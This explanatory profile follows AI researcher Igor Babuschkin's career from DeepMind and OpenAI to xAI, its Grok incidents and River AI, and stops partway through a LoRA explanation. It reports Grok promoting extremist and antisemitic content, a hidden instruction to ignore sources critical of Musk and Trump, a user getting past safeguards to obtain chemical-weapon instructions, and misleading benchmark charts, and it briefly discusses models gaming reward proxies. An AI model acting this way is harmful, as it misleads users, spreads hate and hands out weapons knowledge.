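# Igor Babuschkin: xAI co-founder, AI safety funder and head of River AI

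## Who is Igor Babuschkin, and what did he work on before xAI?

Igor Babuschkin is an AI researcher and engineer who trained as a physicist. He runs River AI, which sells tools for training AI models. Verdict gives his title as chief executive, and Axios (2026) put the company's August 2026 funding round at $1.1 billion. He co-founded xAI with Elon Musk in 2023 and left in August 2025, saying he would fund AI safety research and start-ups through his own firm, Babuschkin Ventures. For roughly six years before xAI, he moved between OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and most of his published research comes from that time.

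| When | Where | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | Dortmund and CERN | Physics |
| 2017–2020 | DeepMind | WaveNet, AlphaStar, early AlphaCode prototypes |
| About November 2020 to early 2022 | OpenAI | Large training runs, the grokking paper |
| April 2022 – February 2023 | DeepMind | Second spell, as a research engineer |
| 2023 – August 2025 | xAI | Co-founder |
| From 2026 | River AI | Founder and chief executive |

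Syncrony's *Who is Igor Babuschkin, former Google employee touted to help Elon Musk* has him at DeepMind from 2017 to 2020, at OpenAI during a 17-month gap, and back at DeepMind from April 2022. It is a poor source, a repost that somebody ran through software that swaps words for synonyms, so Google's parent company, Alphabet, appears as "Letters in order". Better sources agree with the order of the jobs, but the exact months are less certain. A footnote in DeepMind's AlphaCode paper places him at OpenAI by early 2022, and Reuters' *Elon Musk recruits team to develop OpenAI's ChatGPT rival* (2023) describes him as a researcher who had recently left DeepMind.

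The AI models in this report are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI and its closest rivals keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models. An open-weight model is one that anyone may download, run and change. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data or tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

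AI safety is research and practice meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, by accident or because a system pursues the wrong goals. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the goals and values that someone intends for it. Developers, users and the public can want different things, so the term is unclear unless one specifies whose goals are meant.

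### From physics to DeepMind

Babuschkin earned a graduate degree in physics at the Technical University of Dortmund and, according to Syncrony, spent a summer as a research student at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He left physics partly because new discoveries needed ever larger colliders, and partly because of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In *Own Your AI Experience* (2026), an interview by General Catalyst, one of River AI's lead investors, he recalls going into physics to understand the universe and to help people. DeepMind's results in 2015 and 2016 then persuaded him that the most exciting work of the next few years would be in AI.

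At DeepMind he worked on generative models, which produce new data resembling their training data, and on WaveNet, the lab's system for generating speech. He also worked on reinforcement learning, the subject of his best-known paper.

### AlphaStar

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a 2019 *Nature* paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, described AlphaStar, an agent that played the video game StarCraft II at the level of the best human players. Opponents in the game gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing everything the other side does. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and games ran to thousands of actions over about ten minutes.

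Trial and error fails in a space that large. If a program has learned to fight with ground troops, it will fly aircraft badly when it first builds them and lose more often. Reinforcement learning then steers it away from aircraft before it has learned to fly them well enough to win games.

To address this, the team first trained a network on anonymised recordings of human games to predict each action the player took. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players. The team then used reinforcement learning, with winning as the goal. They penalised agents for drifting away from the imitated behaviour, and in some games rewarded them for following a strategy drawn from a human game. This kept the agents using a wide range of human strategies, including those that relied on aircraft.

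Practice against oneself brings a different trouble. Strategies in StarCraft can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that plays only its latest self may go round and round without improving. The team therefore built a league of opponents, which included frozen copies of earlier agents:

- Main agents, the ones meant to become good all-round players, faced the whole league and met most often the opponents that gave them the most trouble.
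- Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, and so hunted for holes in their play.
- League exploiters searched for weaknesses that the league as a whole shared.

Twelve agents trained in this way for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, and the league grew to almost 900 distinct players. Vinyals and colleagues tabulated which players beat which, and found around three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, as the league was designed to ensure.

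DeepMind then had AlphaStar play anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking system. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races, and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) described it as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

That claim needs qualification. The team capped how fast AlphaStar could act and made it view the map through a movable camera, as people do. The professional player who judged these conditions fair also co-wrote the paper. An earlier version with looser limits had won all ten games against two professionals in December 2018, and a prototype with the camera lost a follow-up game. The final rating came from 30 further games per race, on four maps. Because opponents did not know whom they were facing, the games did not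 measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who could play it repeatedly and study its habits.

Babuschkin was a technical lead on the project. The paper lists him second and as one of 20 equal contributors. He helped design and build the agent and was one of six people who did most of the writing. Oriol Vinyals and David Silver led the team. Babuschkin kept some connection with the work for years. The dblp publication list *Igor Babuschkin* includes *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a 2023 follow-up by many of the same people.

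### AlphaCode

AlphaCode wrote computer programs for programming contests. Contestants read a problem in ordinary prose, often framed as a story, devise an algorithm and submit a program, which a server runs against hidden tests. Li, Choi and colleagues first trained models on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub, then fine-tuned them on contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022).

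The models were poor at solving a problem on the first try, so the team had them make up to millions of attempts at each one. To vary the attempts, the team asked for half in Python and half in C++, and attached random topic labels and difficulty ratings to the problem. Every contest problem comes with a few worked examples, so the team ran each program on them and discarded those that gave wrong answers. This removed about 99% of the programs. On roughly one problem in ten, no program passed.

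Thousands of programs could still remain, many of them the same solution written differently, and the team limited itself to ten submissions. It therefore used a separate model to generate new test inputs, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on them, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. The team reasoned that correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

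In simulations of ten recent Codeforces contests, each with more than 5,000 participants, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3%, about level with the median competitor. The team estimated that its rating would beat 72% of recently active Codeforces users. This figure is better because stronger players enter contests more often. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) dates the announcement to 2 February 2022 and publication in *Science* to 8 December. The result is now historical, since AI agents in 2026 often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

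Babuschkin says that he started AlphaCode. Li and colleagues' contribution list is compatible with that but describes a much more modest role. They credit him with work on "initial prototypes of code generation models" and on infrastructure tools, but they name Yujia Li as project lead and David Choi as technical lead, and credit other people with early prototypes too. The GitHub training data came from a snapshot of 14 July 2021, when by the chronology above he had been at OpenAI for months, so others trained the system that produced the contest results.

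The team built AlphaCode with Haiku, a software library that Babuschkin and three colleagues had released in 2020 for writing neural networks.

The AlphaCode paper also includes a short passage on AI safety near its end, warning that coding ability could lead to systems that write and improve themselves, and so to rapidly more advanced ones. The paper has 26 authors, so this is weak evidence of what Babuschkin himself thought in 2022.

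### OpenAI and grokking

Babuschkin told General Catalyst that he was drawn to OpenAI by its belief in scaling, the idea that larger models trained with more computing power would keep getting better. He cited GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models released in 2019 and 2020, as signs that OpenAI's approach was promising. If he joined in late 2020, both were already out, and he should not be counted among their makers. Accounts of his role at OpenAI also differ. Verdict reported that he "had overseen" large-scale training there, while he said in the interview that he "helped on some large training runs".

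Babuschkin's most influential paper from OpenAI, written with four co-authors, was *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). It used a very small model to study how networks pass from memorising examples to following a general rule. The paper used arithmetic modulo a prime number such as 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 96 + 5 makes 4. In the same system, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1.

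There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such division problems, excluding division by zero. The team trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a random half of them and kept the other half for testing. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data showed that 49 is larger than 48 or that either is a number.

In under a thousand training steps, the network was getting almost all the problems it was trained on right, but its accuracy on the other half was no better than chance. This is overfitting, and it normally means that more training will bring little improvement. The team kept training anyway. Accuracy on the unseen problems hardly changed until about step 100,000, then began to climb and came close to 100% near the millionth step. The team called this delayed shift from memorising to generalising "grokking".

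The team ran the million-step experiment without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling a network's weights towards zero, to show how late generalisation can begin. In other experiments, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the alternatives they tried. Grokking was typical only when the training data was barely sufficient; with more data, performance on seen and unseen problems rose more or less together. Near that minimum, on a task about reordering five objects, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the median training time before generalisation by 40–50%. The network never learned some rules, such as the formula x³ + xy² + y, where it just memorised the examples even when given 95% of the table.

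Liu, Michaud and Tegmark helped explain the effect in *Omnigrok* (2022), tracing it to the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, the error on training examples is L-shaped, staying low once the weights are large enough. The error on unseen examples is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training examples right away but generalise only much later, after its weights have shrunk into that range. The three used this explanation to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in the arithmetic tasks where Power's team had found it.

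Interpretability researchers, who examine the insides of trained networks to work out what they compute, took up grokking because the network is tiny, the correct rule is known in advance, and the change in behaviour is easy to see. Power and colleagues had already plotted the weights of a network trained on modular addition and found that the numbers formed a circle, much like the clock face. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside such networks for signs of progress that the accuracy curve does not show. Such signs matter for AI safety because a developer who watched only test scores would have had almost no warning of the sudden improvement. Work on grokking continues, and *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) cites both papers.

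Babuschkin was also interested in reasoning, which he says large models were not yet good at. He co-wrote *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, a 2023 conference paper, with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and four others. By the time it appeared, he had returned to DeepMind and left again, and Musk was recruiting him for a new laboratory. Prakash (2023) reports in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company* that Babuschkin told the news site The Information the laboratory's purpose was to improve the reasoning and "factualness" of language models.

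## What did he do at xAI, and what did he say when Grok went wrong?

Musk recruited Babuschkin in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, and he was now publicly complaining about "woke" AI. According to Prakash, Musk replied "Concerning" when a user posted that ChatGPT would not produce a racial slur even in a hypothetical scenario. Reporters at The Information took his complaints to mean that a rival chatbot would have fewer restrictions. Babuschkin told them that Musk was not aiming for fewer content safeguards.

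He was describing someone else's aims for a laboratory that barely existed. xAI went on to market its chatbot, Grok, partly on its lack of restrictions. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". By February 2025, Grok had an "Unhinged Mode" whose answers xAI described as intentionally objectionable and offensive, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025).

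Babuschkin told General Catalyst in 2026 that he helped start xAI because he wanted another strong competitor with a different philosophy, and models that could reason well enough to help with physics, medicine and engineering. Musk, for his part, hoped that AI would improve his rocket engines. Nobody had yet released a reasoning model, so the founders were betting that language models would get better at reasoning, which they did.

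Babuschkin says his first job at xAI was writing the tools for launching and managing training jobs. He later ran much of the company's engineering, including infrastructure, product and applied AI.

Those early tools mattered because large training runs break often. xAI trains its models on GPUs, processors that carry out many calculations at once. In its first Grok announcement, it listed some of the ways they fail, including manufacturing defects, loose connections, wrong configuration and degraded memory. The GPUs work in step, so a single failure can derail the whole run. xAI wrote software to detect each type of failure and handle it automatically. It used Rust, a programming language whose strict checks catch many bugs before a program runs, and JAX, the numerical library that Babuschkin's earlier Haiku software also uses. The company signed the announcement as a team, so his share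 of the code is unknown.

### The Memphis supercluster

In mid-2024 xAI was renting about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs from Oracle, according to Data Center Dynamics. It was also building its own data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, for 100,000 H100s. Musk called the system Colossus.

Babuschkin described the build in his farewell post. The team had given itself 120 days to finish. Near the deadline, communication between the machines kept failing, and the engineers eventually traced the fault to a wrong setting in the BIOS, the software that configures a computer's hardware before the operating system starts.

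A setting that small can delay a very large machine because GPUs train in step. Each GPU processes its share of the data, then they all exchange results before the next step, so the slowest connection limits the speed of the whole cluster. Colossus uses remote direct memory access (RDMA) for this exchange, which lets one machine read and write another's memory without involving the other's operating system. Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, describes servers with eight GPUs each and a network card for every GPU, so 100,000 GPUs need 12,500 servers. The BIOS affects how the cards and GPUs connect inside each server, so a mistake there can look like a network fault.

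The machines also strained the power supply. Kennedy found that their demand jumped and fell within milliseconds as the GPUs switched between calculating and exchanging results. xAI put large Tesla batteries between the power supply and the machines to smooth out these swings.

The only support for the BIOS story is Babuschkin's own account. The build time and cluster size have more support, but it all comes from people with a stake in the project. Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that the team had brought the 100,000 GPUs online in 122 days "from start to finish", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the GPUs and the network, gave the same figure and added that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Kennedy toured the building and described four halls of 25,000 GPUs each, all running, but Supermicro, which made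 many of the servers, paid for the article.

Musk had announced the start of training much earlier, on 22 July. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated then that xAI had about 32,000 GPUs in place. Data Center Dynamics reported that the site was getting only 8 megawatts from the grid, of the 150 it was designed for. That share would power about 5,000 of the 100,000 GPUs, though xAI was apparently using gas generators as well. So the first training run probably used part of the cluster, and the 122 days refer to the full one. Babuschkin's figure of 120 days is close to Musk's, and even a few months more would have been fast for a system of this size.

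### The Grok releases

xAI released four generations of Grok during Babuschkin's time there:

- **Grok-1** came out on 3 November 2023 as an early test version for a limited number of users in the United States. It scored 73% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.
- **Grok-2** followed in August 2024. xAI trained it on about 15,000 H100s, according to Hetzner.
- **Grok 3** arrived in February 2025. The company trained it on Colossus with ten times the computing power of earlier leading models, according to xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), and used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.
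- **Grok 4** appeared in July 2025. Musk called it "the smartest AI in the world", as Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported.

xAI also released the weights of Grok-1 on 17 March 2024, under a licence that let anyone use and modify them. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes a model with 314 billion weights, a quarter of which are active for any given piece of text. This was the raw model as it stood in October 2023, before any fine-tuning for conversation, so people who downloaded it did not get the chatbot that xAI's customers were using. The announcement does not say who made the decision. Babuschkin later made open-weight models the basis of River AI.

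### February 2025: the system prompt

Within days of Grok 3's release, users posted screenshots in which it answered that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said that xAI had patched it. Futurism's *Get Grokked* found a new line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before the user's first message. If asked who deserved to die, Grok was supposed to reply that an AI is not allowed to make that choice. This kind of instruction blocks an answer without changing the model weights that produced it.

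On 23 February an X user called Wyatt Walls posted another line, from the prompt's section on search results. It was an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Since xAI advertised Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", the line looked like censorship on the owner's behalf.

Babuschkin answered the complaints on X. He wrote that an employee had seen negative posts on X, thought the line would help, and made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said Musk had played no part, and that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, and that "people make mistakes".

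In a post that Latin Times reproduced, he also wrote that xAI deliberately left its system prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what the company was asking of Grok. He told critics that "the system is working as it should".

He had a point, since users could read the instruction and xAI withdrew it once they objected. Had xAI kept its prompts secret, the instruction might have stayed in place much longer. But visible prompts help outsiders notice a bad change only after the company has released it. They also don't show what training has done to the weights, so a company could train a model to avoid criticising its owner without mentioning it in the prompt.

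Critics were more interested in how the line had got there, and VentureBeat collected several of their replies. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. Another user, Chet Long, said of course they could not and accused Babuschkin of damage control. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, objected to Babuschkin blaming an employee in public and called it "next-level toxic behavior".

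De Kraker's question seems reasonable given Babuschkin's account. If reviewers missed the change, xAI's review process failed, and the new employee's unfamiliarity with company culture is a poor explanation. Babuschkin also wrote that he wished the employee had talked to him or asked for confirmation, so he evidently thought he could have stopped the change. There is no evidence that he knew of the line before users found it. But he ran engineering, so he was more responsible than the new employee for a release process that let one person's idea reach the public.

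### The benchmark charts

xAI's claims for Grok 3 drew criticism the same month. The dispute concerned the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and the number of attempts behind each score. Some of xAI's figures for Grok counted the most common answer out of 64 attempts at each problem. This raises scores for much the same reason that grouping programs helped AlphaCode.

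An OpenAI employee pointed out that people were comparing these figures with a score of 86.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which had only one attempt per problem. With one attempt each, Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini both scored lower than o3-mini-high, at 77.3 and 82, according to Data Phoenix. xAI had also published these single-attempt scores.

Babuschkin replied that xAI was following OpenAI's own practice. That may answer a charge of hypocrisy, but it does not make the two kinds of score comparable. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* later called some of the Grok 4 launch charts misleading, partly because xAI had included results in which the model could run Python code on competitions that people take by hand. The evaluator did not think this undermined the overall conclusion about the model's abilities. Nothing connects Babuschkin personally with the Grok 4 charts.

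### May and July 2025

For several hours in May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, even when users asked about something else. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cited the episode, along with the February prompt change, as reason to ask whether Musk or his lieutenants were interfering with Grok's answers for political ends. It also noted that Grok had often contradicted Musk's politics, including on immigration.

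xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that Grok used for its replies on X. Somebody had got round the company's review process, it said, and it promised to publish its prompts and tighten the checks on changes to them. In February, by Babuschkin's account, reviewers had missed a bad instruction. Three months later, by the company's account, an employee could still avoid review altogether. Whatever xAI had changed after the first incident, it had not closed that gap.

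Grok's output was worse in July, when it posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that the underlying language model was not at fault. It blamed an update to the software around the model, which it said had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones, for about 16 hours. Even if that was true, it made little difference to people reading the replies, since xAI had built and released both the model and the software.

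The company gave these explanations, whereas Babuschkin had given his own in February. There is no evidence that he wrote or approved either change. He was a senior engineering leader in both months, so the incidents concern the organisation he helped run, but it is unclear how much authority he had over Grok's account on X. SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025) reported that he spoke only positively about xAI when he left in August. The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin* reported that by then the company was also facing criticism over a new Grok feature that let users generate nude videos of public figures.

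### Criticism of xAI's safety practice

xAI had set out safety aims from the start. Its November 2023 announcement listed research on using AI tools to help people check long or complex answers, on mathematical guarantees that code is correct, and on making models harder to trick. It also promised to work on "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use".

Fifteen months later, those safeguards appeared weak. Linus Ekenstam, a technology entrepreneur, said that Grok 3 had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons, including lists of suppliers. He later reported that xAI had added protections but that he could still get round some of them. VentureBeat relayed his account without saying whether an expert had checked the instructions, so it is better evidence that Grok would answer such requests than that the instructions would have worked.

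In July 2025, after the antisemitic posts and the release of Grok 4, safety researchers at rival laboratories, including Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, openly criticised xAI. A central complaint was that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model for dangers and what it found. Anyone could confirm that xAI had not published one, although the critics' own employers had sometimes published theirs late.

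Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Without published results, outsiders could not judge how thorough the tests were or whether the model had passed them. By June 2026 a former engineer was suing xAI, claiming that it had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety, according to *xAI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit as Former Engineer Raises Alarm* (Negi, 2026).

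xAI did have a written safety policy in draft. In February 2025 it had published a proposed risk framework covering malicious use and loss of control over AI systems. It issued a finished version, along with a short safety document for Grok 4, on 20 August 2025, a week after Babuschkin's last day.

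## Why did he leave xAI, and what has Babuschkin Ventures funded?

Babuschkin announced his departure on X on 13 August 2025, his last day at xAI. Much of the post is thanks and memories, including the story of the Memphis supercluster. He discusses AI safety only near the end of the post, though the reasoning that led him to it starts with his time as a physicist.

### The argument of the farewell post

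Babuschkin wrote that at CERN he had begun to wonder whether superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work, might help us learn more about the universe than bigger colliders would. He asked whether AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

By early 2023 he believed the field was close to a recipe for superintelligence, and that AI would soon reason better than people do. SiliconANGLE quoted his worry: "How could we ensure that this technology is used for good?" Musk had been warning about powerful AI for years, and the two men found they shared a vision of AI that benefits humanity, so they recruited engineers and started xAI.

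Later in the post, Babuschkin returns to this worry and describes a recent dinner with Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark showed him a photo of his young sons and asked how we can build AI safely so that our children can flourish. Babuschkin wrote that the question moved him deeply.

AlphaStar had shown him how powerful reinforcement learning becomes at scale. The leading models were beginning to act on their own for longer and across more kinds of task. He expected this to make them increasingly capable, and concluded that studying and advancing AI safety would become critical.

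A more capable system isn't automatically more dangerous, and Babuschkin did not say what he thought would go wrong. His AlphaStar example suggests one possibility. AlphaStar's goal was to win, which the game could score, but no program can compute whether children are flourishing. Developers therefore have to train on a stand-in, such as how highly people rate a model's answers. A model trained hard on a stand-in can learn to raise the score in ways its developers never wanted, and the longer it acts alone, the more it can do before anyone notices.

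Babuschkin may have had this in mind, since he knew reinforcement learning well. But he could equally have been thinking of criminals who use capable agents to break into computers, which would require quite different research. His post named no particular danger or research programme, so it is little help in predicting what he would fund.

In 2023 Babuschkin responded to worries about powerful AI by building a new company, xAI, with the right mission, but in 2025 he left it to support safety research from outside. He never explained what had changed. He may have thought that xAI had done its part, that it had fallen short, or that somebody else could now run its engineering while he did something new, all of which are consistent with his post.

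He had only praise for xAI. He wrote that it had shipped leading models faster than any other company in history, and he thanked Musk for teaching him to work with extreme urgency. He did not mention Grok's antisemitic posts from the previous month or the complaint that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card. His praise for speed is in tension with that complaint, because testing a model for dangers and writing up the results takes time.

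He signed off with "The singularity is near, but humanity's future is bright!" The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI starts to advance faster than people can follow or predict.

### Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The non-profit campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, above all from AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI.

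When Tegmark put the question to Babuschkin, he already had a partial answer, which was to slow AI development down. Babuschkin took up the question, but his post doesn't call for a pause, and half of his plan was to invest in companies that build AI.

The institute also publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI companies in areas such as risk assessment, openness about testing, and plans for controlling very capable systems. In July 2025, about a month before Babuschkin left, they gave xAI a D. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. xAI then published its finished risk framework, but got another D in December 2025.

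An advocacy group runs the project that produced those grades, and the panel graded every company harshly. No company got above a C+ in either edition, and Meta also got a D both times. Still, a D put xAI clearly behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it is consistent with what safety researchers at rival laboratories had been saying that summer.

### What outsiders made of the exit

Press accounts offered several explanations, and most of them go further than Babuschkin did.

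Babuschkin described the dinner with Tegmark in his post while explaining what he wanted to do next. SiliconANGLE reported that he decided to leave after the dinner, but he did not write that, and he might already have been planning to go when it took place. The same article reported that he grew up in the United States, which is not in the post either, so it is unreliable on details he left out.

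The Decoder acknowledged that Babuschkin did not link his departure to Grok's troubles, but thought the timing suggested that "internal tensions and ethical concerns may have played a role". This is plausible, because he had run engineering at a company that safety researchers were openly criticising, and he said on leaving that he would fund the kind of work they accused it of neglecting.

The timing, however, is poor evidence. Grok had caused public controversies in February, May, July and August, so anyone who left xAI in the spring or summer of 2025 would have left within about three months of one. A colleague's account or a later remark by Babuschkin would be much stronger evidence, and The Decoder had neither.

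The business press treated the exit as ordinary turnover. Verdict grouped it with the departures of Robert Keele, xAI's head of legal, and Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, and noted how much OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were spending. It did not mention Grok's failures. Outlook Business' *Igor Babuschkin Quits Elon Musk’s xAI to Launch AI-Safety-Focused Venture Capital Firm* also pointed to fierce competition for AI staff. But Babuschkin didn't join a rival laboratory, which is the kind of move that competition might explain.

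Outlook Business also quoted him as saying that he left to "become a founder again", and he did found another company the following year. If accurate, the quote is the closest he came to giving a personal reason. But it is not in his farewell post, and the article does not make clear where he said it, so it is weak evidence.

Babuschkin said publicly that he wanted to work on AI safety next, but he did not say why he no longer wanted to work at xAI or whether he thought he could have done the safety work there.

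### The other co-founders

Twelve people founded xAI, counting Musk. Babuschkin was the third to leave, and the others soon followed.

| Co-founder | Left | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | About April 2024 | Oversaw infrastructure; returned to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Former Google engineer |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Ran much of engineering; announced Babuschkin Ventures |
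| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Left for health reasons |
| Tony Wu | 9 February 2026 | Led the reasoning team |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Led research and safety |
| Guodong Zhang | March 2026 | Oversaw image generation |

Kosic left about a month before xAI announced a $6 billion funding round. Fortune (2024) obtained the slides xAI had shown investors while raising the money, and they featured him prominently as a founding member.

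Six of xAI's twelve co-founders had left by 11 February 2026, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). That was more than half of the eleven besides Musk, who stayed. Zhang left a month later. The other four had gone by August, when The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own models* reported that all eleven had left.

Nolan called the reasons for the departures unclear. Musk had just merged xAI with his rocket company SpaceX, and there were reports of tension inside xAI over the pace of product development and the technical demands on staff. Musk wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Babuschkin had overseen much of what Musk now wanted to rebuild, though Musk's remark did not single out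 anyone's work.

Ten other xAI co-founders have also left, at least one of them for a competitor, so Babuschkin's exit looks less like a safety-minded founder leaving a careless company than it would on its own. Something about working at xAI may have driven many of them out. But the reports of tension date from 2026, and Babuschkin left in August 2025, so it would be a guess to apply them to him.

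The praise in Babuschkin's farewell is weak evidence of his private opinion of Grok or of xAI's approach to safety, because people leaving Musk's companies at that time tended to be polite in public whatever had just happened. Ba, who had been responsible for safety at xAI, thanked Musk and promised to stay close as a friend of the team. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, just after Grok's antisemitic posts, and did not mention them in her farewell.

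### Babuschkin Ventures

Babuschkin set up his new firm to support AI safety research and to back start-ups building "AI and agentic systems that advance humanity and unlock the mysteries of our universe". Agentic systems carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

Several reports treated the two aims as one. Verdict wrote that the firm would support research and start-ups "in the AI safety sector", and The Decoder called it a fund focused on AI safety. In Babuschkin's own wording, only the research has to be about safety. A start-up selling AI agents to physics laboratories would meet the second aim even if it did no safety work. Some such investments could make AI more capable without making it safer, and he did not explain how he would choose between them.

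The two aims also need different kinds of funding. A venture firm buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them later for more. Much safety research happens at universities and non-profits, which have no shares to sell, so supporting it usually means giving money away. Babuschkin did not say how he would divide his money between grants and investments, or whether he would bring in other investors. Outlook Business noted at the time that the firm had not yet announced its partners or portfolio companies.

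More than a year later, there is no known public record of Babuschkin Ventures' grants, investments, partners or fund size.

The firm could still have funded several researchers or companies without leaving a record that outsiders would easily find. Private foundations in the United States have to list their grants in public tax filings, but venture firms don't. A firm that raises money from outsiders will usually file a short notice with the financial regulator, but a person investing only their own money doesn't have to. Start-ups often name only their largest investors when they announce a funding round.

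It does mean that outsiders can't credit him with funding any particular safety research. The announcement is evidence of what he intended in August 2025. Confirming what he has funded since would require a recipient who names him or a list from the firm.

Babuschkin incorporated River AI on 20 April 2026, a little over eight months after announcing Babuschkin Ventures. According to The Next Web, Forbes reported in May that he planned to put up to $100 million of his own money into the new company. No comparable figure is known for the fund. The Next Web also wrote that he had left xAI "initially to set up a venture firm", which suggests that he has moved on from the fund, but there is no report that he closed it.

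## What is River AI building, and does his argument that it will be safe hold?

Babuschkin incorporated River AI in Nevada in April 2026 and announced it in June. Before the announcement, Forbes' *xAI Cofounder Igor Babuschkin In Talks To Raise Up To $1 Billion* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said he was seeking a valuation of up to $5 billion and also planned to invest his own money.

In August River announced that it had raised $1.1 billion, slightly more than the reported target. The money came from a seed round and a Series A, according to SiliconANGLE's *Personalized AI startup River AI raises $1.1B from consortium backed by Nvidia* (2026). General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the investment. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and Singapore's state investor Temasek also invested. River did not disclose its valuation, so the $5 billion figure comes only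 from people close to the talks, who mentioned it three months earlier.

### The River API

An API is an interface that lets one company's software use another's. With most AI APIs, a developer sends text to a model, gets text back and pays by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. River's API also lets the developer change the model itself by adjusting its weights.

Suppose an insurer wants a small model that reads claim letters and fills in a form. Its developer picks an open-weight model and gives it old letters for which staff have already completed the forms. The model writes several answers to each letter, and the developer's own program scores them, perhaps with a point for every correct field. River's machines then adjust the weights to make the better answers more likely. The changed model writes the next batch of answers, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the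 insurer can keep the model, which has been trained for this one job.

This loop is hard to run because laboratories often generate answers on one group of GPUs and train on another, with different software. Every update has to reach the machines that generate the answers. The two sets of software also have to calculate the same probability that the model would write each answer, because the training calculation uses that probability. River handles both problems for its customers, according to The Next Web. It charges customers for the tokens they use in training and running the model, so they do not pay for idle GPUs.

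River keeps the work cheap with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W' = W + BA

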